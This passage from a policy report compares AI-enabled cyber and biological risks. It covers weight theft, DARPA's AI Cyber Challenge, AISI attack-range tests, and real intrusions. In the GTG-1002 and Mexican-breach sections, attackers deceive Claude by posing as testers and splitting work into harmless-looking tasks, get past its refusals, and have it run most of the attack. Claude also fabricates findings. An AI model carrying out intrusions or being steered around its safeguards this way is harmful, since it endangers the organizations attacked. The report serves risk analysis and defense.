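4. Anyone who breaks into an AI company and steals its best model can remove the safeguards, including those against biological weapons.
5. Cyber misuse will therefore arrive sooner and happen more often, and protection against hackers supports every other protection. It should come first.

The nearest thing to a cyber-first ranking from 2023 is the UK government's forecast of risks up to 2025, which put digital risks highest for both likelihood and impact. The government ranked them highly because it expected AI to make familiar attacks faster, larger and more effective. It expected less from AI in advanced hacking over that period. It considered experiments in finding software flaws and avoiding detection much less mature than the use of AI for personalized phishing, and thought criminals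 were less likely to succeed in creating new kinds of malware. For weapons, it expected obstacles such as equipment and tacit knowledge to persist, though it noted that these barriers had been falling. The forecast left out military uses of AI, which removed some of the most capable attackers from the comparison.

At least one press report, Decision Marketing's *Govt paints grim picture of future as AI Summit looms*, kept the officials' emphasis by opening with cyber attacks, fraud and scams, whereas coverage of Amodei's testimony three months earlier had led with biological weapons. But the forecast covered only about 18 months, so it supported early attention to cyber rather than a lasting priority.

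The overlap between coding and hacking skills was also known in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues pointed it out. A company that sells a coding assistant cannot easily leave out the ability to notice flaws, because that is part of the job. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, see Mythos as a demonstration that advanced cyber abilities emerge when developers train models to be software engineers. They expect something similar in biology, since the leading AI companies also want models that can do biological research. If they are right, the second premise helps explain why cyber came first but gives no reason to expect biology to stay behind.

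Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied much of the support for the third and fourth premises in June 2024. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, lists what government hackers had already done without advanced AI: broken into iPhones with only a phone number, found dozens of zero-days a year, and stolen 22 million security clearance files from the US government. These hackers were already capable and were employed to attack, whereas Amodei's biological attacker is a rare person whom AI might one day make capable.

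Aschenbrenner's main subject was the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. He wrote that all other protective measures "are for naught" if a terrorist or rogue state can simply steal the model. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues had raised the subject in an interim report in 2023, and they published their final RAND report on securing weights in 2024. They described weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

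Securing model weights well takes years, which strengthens the case for having started early. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most companies at Level 2 or 3 on a scale where Level 5 is needed against the most capable states. It estimates that reaching Level 5 could take five years of research and development. By that estimate, a company that expected to have a dangerous model in 2028 needed to begin in 2023. Aschenbrenner noted that Google DeepMind, which perhaps had the best security of any AI company, placed itself at Level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4.

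Even the stronger safeguards in Anthropic's 2025 policy left part of this gap open. The security standard triggered by the CBRN-3 threshold covers criminals, terrorists and broad, untargeted hacking by states, but excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic explained that further tests should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully add to the harm such programs could already do. This addresses what a hostile state could do with the model itself, but not Aschenbrenner's worry that dangerous technology would spread to dozens of other states.

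However, the argument from theft supports protecting AI companies from hackers, whether or not the hackers use AI, which is somewhat different from what cyber-first advocates need to show. A government could accept the whole argument, spend heavily on that protection, and still worry less about AI-assisted crime than about biological weapons. The theft is also alarming partly because of what the thief might do next, and one of Aschenbrenner's examples is the spread of new weapons of mass destruction. To that extent, the argument relies on the same concern as the case for biology. Aschenbrenner also did not think the theft of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would matter much. He worried most about China stealing a model that could automate AI research.

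Another reply to Amodei is that cyber attacks could themselves be catastrophic. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticizes well-known surveys of AI risk for warning of disaster without specifying how an AI system would cause large-scale damage. It argues that military AI agents could do so by attacking the infrastructure that modern life depends on. If that is realistic, the gap in deaths between the two risks may be smaller than Amodei assumes, although he would still have to be wrong by a wide margin for cyber attacks to kill as many people as a pandemic.

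David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, had dismissed most warnings about AI as hypotheticals from ideological "doomers," but Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that he conceded the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side." This is a limited cyber-first view, because it rests on which danger Sacks could already see.

Security specialists have disagreed about how serious the danger is. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, Juraj Jánošík of the security company ESET says criminals are already using AI. The same article quotes the researcher John Halstead, whose team leaned toward what he called "the more cyber-chill takes" on catastrophic harm. The two views are compatible, since AI can help many criminals without enabling anyone to bring down a power grid.

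### The case against a ranking

One objection to both rankings is that nobody in 2023 had enough evidence to justify strong rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (April 2024). Experts had told policymakers that language models would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy," but within a year, studies by RAND, OpenAI and a congressional commission had found that the models of the time added little or no danger. ITIF concluded that rules based on the first warnings would have held back innovation without solving the biosecurity problem. It called a ban on openly released models, which some experts had proposed, a severe overreaction, and preferred to strengthen biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

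The RAND conclusion that ITIF quotes is about the "current generation" of language models, while Amodei had warned the Senate about models two to three years away. Tests of existing models could neither confirm nor refute his forecast, so ITIF is wrong to describe the new studies as a reversal. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that a review in December 2024 still found no immediate risk, but that by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to a level that could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. ITIF's point about timing is stronger, because the experts had given their warnings before anyone had done the studies.

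The way the warnings spread gives this objection some support. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists traces much of the attention to one classroom experiment, which people cited as an example of how AI could help someone with no scientific background. A news report in *Science* led to many more, which helped bring the subject to leaders such as Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* similarly describes a flurry of media coverage, often featuring the heads of companies and think tanks, that turned into policy. A warning that spreads this way may be correct, but an official who heard it from several people in 2023 may have been hearing about the same experiment each time.

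Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a related complaint in early 2024 in *AI Biorisk*, an essay in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. He wrote that prominent papers backed up their claims by citing other papers that had no evidence either. He also objected that Anthropic had asked for strict regulation based on research it wouldn't share. Keeping details of weapons research private is sensible, but it meant the public couldn't check one of the most influential warnings of the year.

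Ball's larger argument would hold even if the evidence were better. He thought AI models were "precisely the wrong layer" at which to stop a biological attack. He argued that software is a form of knowledge that spreads easily, and that a fine from the Commerce Department would not deter someone planning mass murder. Rules for the most capable models would also quickly become outdated. The French company Mistral had just released an open model that matched GPT-3.5 at about a quarter of its size, and researchers had trained a model for designing mRNA sequences with computing power that would cost about $1,000 to rent. To keep such tools from everyone who might misuse them, a government would have to remove models, data and software from the internet, which Ball thought impossible without something like China's censorship system.

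He proposed controls on the physical steps instead, including export limits on DNA and RNA synthesis machines, mandatory synthesis screening, and identity checks on customers of data centers and of "cloud labs," automated laboratories that people can operate remotely. For this reason, he supported part of the 2023 White House order, but he criticized its computing thresholds.

Ball and ITIF were writing about biology, and neither claimed that cyber deserved more attention. Their objection to rules without evidence would apply to cyber too. Ball's alternative is harder to apply to hacking, which has no comparable physical steps to control. If rules on models are unenforceable in cyber as well, the main option left is better defense, such as finding and repairing flaws faster.

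Amodei later accepted part of the argument about evidence. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that laws drafted in 2023 and 2024 might have missed the most important risks because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic had therefore chosen to support transparency rules, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. By Ball's account, Amodei had gone further in his 2023 testimony and proposed regulating AI models like cars or airplanes. He compared AI to airplanes again in 2026, when he thought the dangers had become definite enough for binding rules.

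The proposal Amodei made that June doesn't rank biology and cyber. Independent testers would examine powerful models for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that presented an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Amodei believed in January that biology was by far the greatest worry, but he evidently saw no need for the law to put it first.

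Leicht and Phillips-Robins offer another reason to avoid a single ranking: the two risks need different preparations. Organizations such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them. They may have needed only a few weeks. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting outbreaks take much longer. Reviewing models before release could help with both risks, but a government that relied on such reviews for biology would discover the danger with most of these preparations still to make.

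On this view, "biology first" is too vague to guide an official. It could mean starting earlier, spending more or imposing stricter rules, and the long preparation times directly support only starting earlier. An official might sensibly begin work on vaccines years ahead and still spend more each year on cyber defense.

Limited staff and money can still force a ranking. In 2023, Anthropic had to choose which tests to develop first, and it chose biology. A government agency with six specialists and two urgent problems faces the same choice, even if it has the right tools for both.

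### Where the views part

The first dispute is about timing. Amodei testified to the same timeline of two to three years for biology and cyber, and hardly anyone now disputes that cyber came first. SecureBio sees the delay in biology as time to prepare, while someone who shares Ball's doubts may see it as a sign that laboratory work is a real barrier. By June 2026 Amodei was writing that biological risks "may soon follow," which leaves the length of the delay open.

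People who are able to carry out a biological attack may still choose not to. Amodei considers this the best objection to his own view, and one he has rarely heard. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and may take months of patience that most violent individuals don't have. He answers that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and that even if the motive is rare, one attacker is enough. He thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as many people become able to carry one out, but sees a serious risk over several years. Cyber attackers can make money or steal secrets, so their motives are much less in doubt.

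People also differ on how much weight to give the worst case. Amodei's most extreme example is "mirror life," organisms built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in all known life. Existing creatures might be unable to break these organisms down, so they could spread without limit and, at worst, destroy all life on Earth. According to a 2024 scientific report, somebody could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei says AI would have to be far more capable than today's to speed this up much, but he still wants such obscure dangers treated as a first-class risk because of the harm they could do. A planner who starts from likely yearly losses would give more weight to frequent harms, such as fraud and extortion.

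The ranking also depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Anthropic treated the two risks differently in 2025 partly because cyber defenders might benefit from the same abilities as attackers. Amodei hoped defense could keep up "if we invest in it properly," so his reason for ranking cyber lower assumes that somebody pays for cyber defense. If officials spent less on defense because of the lower ranking, they would weaken the reason for it.

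The last dispute is about what policy can change. A government's next million dollars or next law may do more to reduce the smaller risk than the larger one. Ball took the biological danger seriously enough to want mandatory screening of DNA orders, but thought the lower computing threshold for biological models was a poor way to deal with it. Somebody could agree with the 2023 White House that biology came first and still reject one of its main measures.

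## How quickly AI learned to find and exploit software flaws

In a 2023 warning to senators, Amodei estimated that large-scale misuse would start between mid-2025 and mid-2026. His timing was about right for the underlying cyber abilities. In the summer of 2025, AI systems found most of the flaws planted in a large government contest, and in April 2026 a model took over a simulated company network from start to finish for the first time. It is harder to judge how well people in 2023 could have predicted this, because the models they could test were poor at hacking.

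### What the models of 2023 could do

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published with the model in March 2023, described the model's risks and the company's tests for them. GPT-4 could draft phishing emails and explain some vulnerabilities, but it was no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws or moving through a network, and it was worse at finding new flaws. OpenAI attributed these limits to the model's tendency to make things up and the limited amount of text it could handle at once.

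The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models since 2023, grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks, meant for someone with one to three years in the field, rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025.

An official who ranked the risks in 2023 by what models could already do would therefore have had little reason to put cyber first. The reasons to expect stronger cyber abilities were indirect, mainly that hacking overlaps with programming.

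In August 2023 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest with $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that could find and repair software flaws by themselves. In a statement from DARPA (2024), Andrew Carney, who managed the program, recalled that "we didn't know if our hypothesis would be proven" when it began. By the foresight standard, this is evidence on both sides, because officials thought the ability plausible enough to fund, but the people closest to the question did not know whether the systems would work.

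### From source code to patch

The teams built cyber reasoning systems, programs that search software for flaws, prove they are real and write patches, with no human help once they start. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the contest and was written by a group that includes several competitors and organizers.

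The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, such as Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. They wrote most of these flaws by hand so that the flaws would not be in a language model's training data. In some tasks a system had to search a whole program, and in others only a recent set of changes. Each scored program came with harnesses, small pieces of code that each feed inputs to one part of the program.

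Security researchers have long searched for flaws by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until it fails. Fuzzing is inexpensive and thorough, but it works poorly when a program checks its inputs carefully. Random changes to a spreadsheet file, for instance, mostly produce a damaged file that the program rejects before running the faulty code.

A language model can get past such checks by reading the source code and working out what a valid file looks like. In the contest, the models usually wrote short Python scripts that generated suitable inputs. If a model's input almost caused a crash, the fuzzer could vary it until it did. In some systems, the fuzzer also gave the model a record of the code that earlier inputs had not reached, so that the model could target that code.

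An input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave counted as proof of a vulnerability. To repair the flaw, an AI agent read the crash report, traced the cause and edited the code. The system then rebuilt the program, reran the same input and usually ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the agent tried again.

A proof earned one or two points and a patch three to six, with fewer points for slower work. Systems could also earn up to a point for judging whether an outside report of a flaw was correct, and up to seven for correctly linking the findings that belonged to one flaw. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report, give the score for each task as:

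*score* = *accuracy* × (*discovery* + *repair* + *report checks* + *linking*)

The accuracy multiplier barely affected a team that was right 90% of the time, but it cut the score by 6% for a team that was right half the time and by 13% for one that was right 40% of the time. This penalty moved the team Theori from second place to third.

This scoring rewarded fixing flaws far more than finding them. The winner, Team Atlanta, got about 171 of its 393 points from patches and 80 from proofs. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found 41 planted flaws to Team Atlanta's 43, but came sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its system.

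### The results of the 2025 final

The scored round of the final began in late June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. DARPA announced the results that August.

| | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Real flaws patched | None reported | 11 |
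| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The slides that Carney showed on stage in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* give lower rates for the same work in the final, with teams finding 77% of 70 planted flaws and patching 61%. The organizers later recounted the flaws and revised the total to 63, which gives the 86% and 68% in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, includes the same correction. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA also describes it as a share of the flaws that teams identified. The 43 patches would be 80% of the 54 identified flaws.

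The reported number of real flaws, which nobody had planted, also changed. DARPA first reported 18, including one that the software's maintainers had found and fixed at the same time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

Better AI models account for only part of the large improvement since the semifinal. The teams also had another year to build their systems, and the organizers changed the rules. In the semifinal, a team needed its own proof of a flaw to get credit for patching it. In the final, the organizers checked each patch against every team's proofs, which helped systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them.

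DARPA also publicized an average cost of about $152 per task, and compared it with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. But on Carney's slides, $152 is the average cost of any success, which could be a proof, a patch, a correct judgment of a report or a set of linked findings. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws in DARPA's count. That is too high an estimate for a single system, because the seven teams often paid to find the same flaw, but $152 is certainly too low.

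To test how much of the work needed AI, Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the same software. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs tend to have stricter formats. Six of the seven contest systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and they credit most of that advantage to language models. The models therefore added a good deal, but less than the total of 54 flaws suggests.

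The patches were less reliable than the automatic test results suggested. When Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler AI repair tools on the planted flaws, experts who read the patches judged that 38% of one tool's passing patches and 46% of the other's were wrong. The two highest-scoring contest systems did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. One faulty patch passed the tests and stopped an image program from crashing, but it produced the wrong colors along the edges of pictures.

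The main limitation of the AI Cyber Challenge for the comparison with biology is that competitors did not have to attack anything. An input that crashes a program proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually wants to control the program, and turning a crash into control can take much more work. In an earlier DARPA contest, held from 2014 to 2016, automated systems did exploit one another's software. As Kim and colleagues point out, the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge worked separately on programs that the organizers supplied. The final is good evidence that by mid-2025 AI could help find and repair flaws in ordinary software, but it provides little evidence of how well AI could break into a network.

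### Real flaws outside the contest

By the time of the final, Google had already shown that AI could find new flaws in widely used software. In November 2024 it announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its security researchers and Google DeepMind, had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones and computers. Google's researchers believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown flaw of this kind in widely used software. They had chosen SQLite partly because Team Atlanta had found a real bug there during the semifinal. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. The announcement came almost exactly a year after Biden signed the executive order, too late to inform it. In August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found.

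Anthropic made much larger claims on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarizes Anthropic's claims that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and had linked several flaws into longer attacks. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the number of bugs in the tens of thousands.

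A total like that can't show how much better Mythos was than earlier models. *FrontierCyber*, by the security company Irregular, explains that the number of flaws a model finds in the wild depends on the software chosen, the tools provided, the timing of the search and luck. Once someone has reported a flaw, it is no longer a fair test for another model. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker, for example because the faulty code never runs on the systems people use.

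Public records show a sharp rise in reported flaws. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* that, across 21 notable organizations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These flaws were tracked in a standard database, which makes them better evidence than a company's own total. But a person, an older model or Mythos could have found any one of them.

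Epoch AI was cautious about crediting Mythos. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in computing credits to organizations that used the model to secure their software, and so much extra searching might have turned up many of the same flaws with an older model. Curl, a program for transferring data, was an unusually good test because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new type of flaw.

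The evidence is stronger for exploits. Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that some skeptics who had called the two models equal were often using results from an early version of Mythos, or from tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

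Even Mythos had trouble completing a whole attack. On one of those tests, which requires a model to carry out an operation from start to finish, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model.

Early users' accounts of uplift are mixed. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes one unnamed person who said that Mythos found more than earlier models did, even with less detailed instructions, and so lowered the barrier to entry. Axios emphasizes that people still had to direct the new models and check their results. Experts would find that checking easier than beginners would, so the models might most help people who were already dangerous.

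### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people or AI agents can practice. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones," represents a company network of about twenty machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16.

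Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the same model, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts on "Cooling Tower," a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed that range before. The first version had got stuck on the range's ordinary computers and never reached the industrial equipment.

The results depend partly on how much computing the testers pay for. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing improved their progress by roughly the same amount, with no sign of a limit. AISI estimated that a full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so an attacker with more money might get further than AISI did with the same model.

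AISI has also tried to measure the speed of progress. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of shorter tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

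These doubling times are rough. AISI measured how long human experts took for only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. But the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months no matter which single model was left out, so the finding that progress was fast is more reliable than any exact rate.

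Skill at these tests also spread quickly to models that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in the summer of 2026 the leading downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Developers can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. However, the downloadable models had matched only the closed models from before Mythos, and AISI did not know whether they would make the same jump as Mythos.

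### The step to defended networks

"The Last Ones" was an easy target in some important respects. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against good defenses.

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy," which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It had stronger security, and AISI had not deliberately left a way to take it over. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had spent five months designing and building the range, and GPT-6.2 Astra produced the fastest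 solution in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

That result partly addresses the objection to the earlier tests, because the models could no longer succeed just by finding a route that the testers had planted, and AISI observed them doing original security research. But the network still had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also noted, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. An attacker who wants money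 rather than one particular victim can choose a company with worse security.

### Whether cyber really came before biology

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" risk level for cyber, as a precaution. About seven months later, on September 1, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level, the highest on its scale. But OpenAI had already taken the same precaution for biology in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk. Biology reached that level first partly because of how OpenAI defined the levels. From the start, its framework had required only useful advice in biology but something closer to independent work in cyber.

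By late 2025, models had far surpassed PhD-level experts on AISI's written questions about biology but failed half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks. Someone who judged the risks by what models knew could reasonably have thought biology was ahead. But models could finish cyber work by themselves before they could finish biology work, and that ability matters more in an attack on a network than in one that needs a laboratory.

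## How much of real intrusions AI has carried out

In AISI's tests, nobody defended the simulated networks, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the hardest network. Real attackers often have to get past both defenders and safeguards, and some have done so. Since September 2025, AI agents have done most of the hands-on work in several intrusion campaigns, and the people running them have stolen a great deal of data. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security services, and the harm they report is still well below that of the worst earlier cyber attacks.

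### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, for cyberattacks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labeled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but named no victims and gave no estimate of the damage.

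A person started each attack by entering a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. Once inside, it tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted through the data it found. The attackers had built software that split this work into small tasks that each looked harmless. They also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defenses.

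People made the decisions at three main points. They approved the move from studying a target to breaking in, approved using stolen passwords to go further into the network, and chose which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Overall, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But an invented password is only a small setback for an attacker, who can find the mistake by trying it.

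A more autonomous attack isn't necessarily more harmful. In August 2025, Anthropic described a hacker who used Claude Code for theft and extortion against at least 17 organizations, some in health care and emergency services. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. People directed that operation much more closely than GTG-1002's, but it had more known victims.

### The dispute over the 80 to 90%

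Anthropic based its percentage on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. It did not explain how it weighed thousands of automated requests against one human decision, which heavily affects the result. Going by the hours in Anthropic's own examples, people did between 1% and 14% of the work. Their share would be much larger if the count included building the attack software. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built this software and that building it was the hardest part.

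Klein also estimated that the same campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. This estimate is a better measure of uplift than the percentage because it compares the work with and without AI. It suggests that AI let skilled hackers attack more targets at once, but it is little evidence of how much AI would help a beginner. It is also Anthropic's own estimate. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave the company credit for disclosing the campaign but objected that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had to step in.

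Other researchers complained that they could not check the report because it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses and file fingerprints) that other organizations could look for on their own networks. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont added that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs but did not want to make them public. That may have helped the recipients, but everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's word.

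The harshest critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic does stand to gain from reporting that its model is powerful and that its monitoring caught spies. But LeCun worked for a competitor, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that the campaign was invented. The report also includes details that a company would be unlikely to invent to sell its product, such as how easily the attackers fooled Claude and how often Claude's results were wrong.

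The attribution to China also rests mainly on Anthropic's evidence. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and working hours of nine to six with weekends off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker could watch them, and suspected that they wanted Washington to notice. There is some outside evidence, however, that hackers linked to China use AI. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published technical indicators for another group with suspected links to China. Volexity had high confidence that the group used language models, partly because some of the group's decisions made no sense.

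GTG-1002 would still matter for the comparison with biology even if AI did only half of the work. It appeared near the start of the period when Amodei had expected large-scale misuse. The British forecast that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 also held up, since people still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Much of the evidence for the next large case came from outside the AI companies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found records that an attacker had left exposed online, including long conversations with Claude. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit concluded that the attacker had taken 150 gigabytes from Mexican government agencies, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people,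 so that figure can't be a count of living taxpayers.

Gambit's fuller report in April 2026 covered nine agencies from December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* says Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. The attacker entered more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands, about five per prompt. A person was therefore giving instructions throughout, so the 75% probably doesn't mean the same kind of independence as the 80 to 90% for GTG-1002. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got around its safeguards in about 40 minutes.

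Some of the supposed victims disputed the breach. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access, the state of Jalisco denied any break-in to its networks, and SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. But Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and acknowledged that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards. Gambit had a reason to want attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its first findings.

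Gambit asked a second security firm, Dragos, to examine part of the evidence. Dragos specializes in industrial systems and studied more than 350 files from the intrusion into Monterrey's water utility. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, explains that Claude came across a server connected to the utility's industrial equipment and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. Claude then tried a long list of passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the equipment.

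Dragos also found that the attacker had used OpenAI's models on the collected data, whereas OpenAI had said that its tools refused the attempts it identified. None of the techniques was new. AI mainly made the work faster, because Claude built and repaired tools in hours rather than the usual days or weeks. It also supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker seems to have lacked. This is better evidence that AI can make attackers more capable than anything in the GTG-1002 report, although here the extra knowledge led only to a failed attempt.

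Later attackers in the region had more difficulty. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied two 2026 campaigns against organizations in Mexico, Ecuador and Brazil. In the Brazilian campaign, attackers tried to install nine versions of one tool within two hours. In both campaigns, they left their own servers publicly accessible, which allowed the researchers to study them. Unit 42 partly inferred the use of AI from file names and the attackers' trial and error, so its evidence of AI use is weaker than Gambit's. If the inference is right, AI helped these attackers get past technical obstacles but did not prevent careless mistakes such as exposing their servers.

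### The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some biological cases. This time Anthropic published technical indicators for several of the hacking groups, which partly addressed the main complaint about its earlier report.

One group, GTG-10007, targeted about 50 organizations around the world. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in the city of Changsha, and two were undergraduates. Anthropic describes three thefts or intrusions, in which the group took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company, gained the ability to change a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Like GTG-1002, the group targeted far more organizations than it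 is known to have breached.

GTG-10007 also had AI agents search security products for new flaws, even while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, which would once have required several specialists. But the students weren't novices. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

The other main cases differ in who attacked and in what AI changed:

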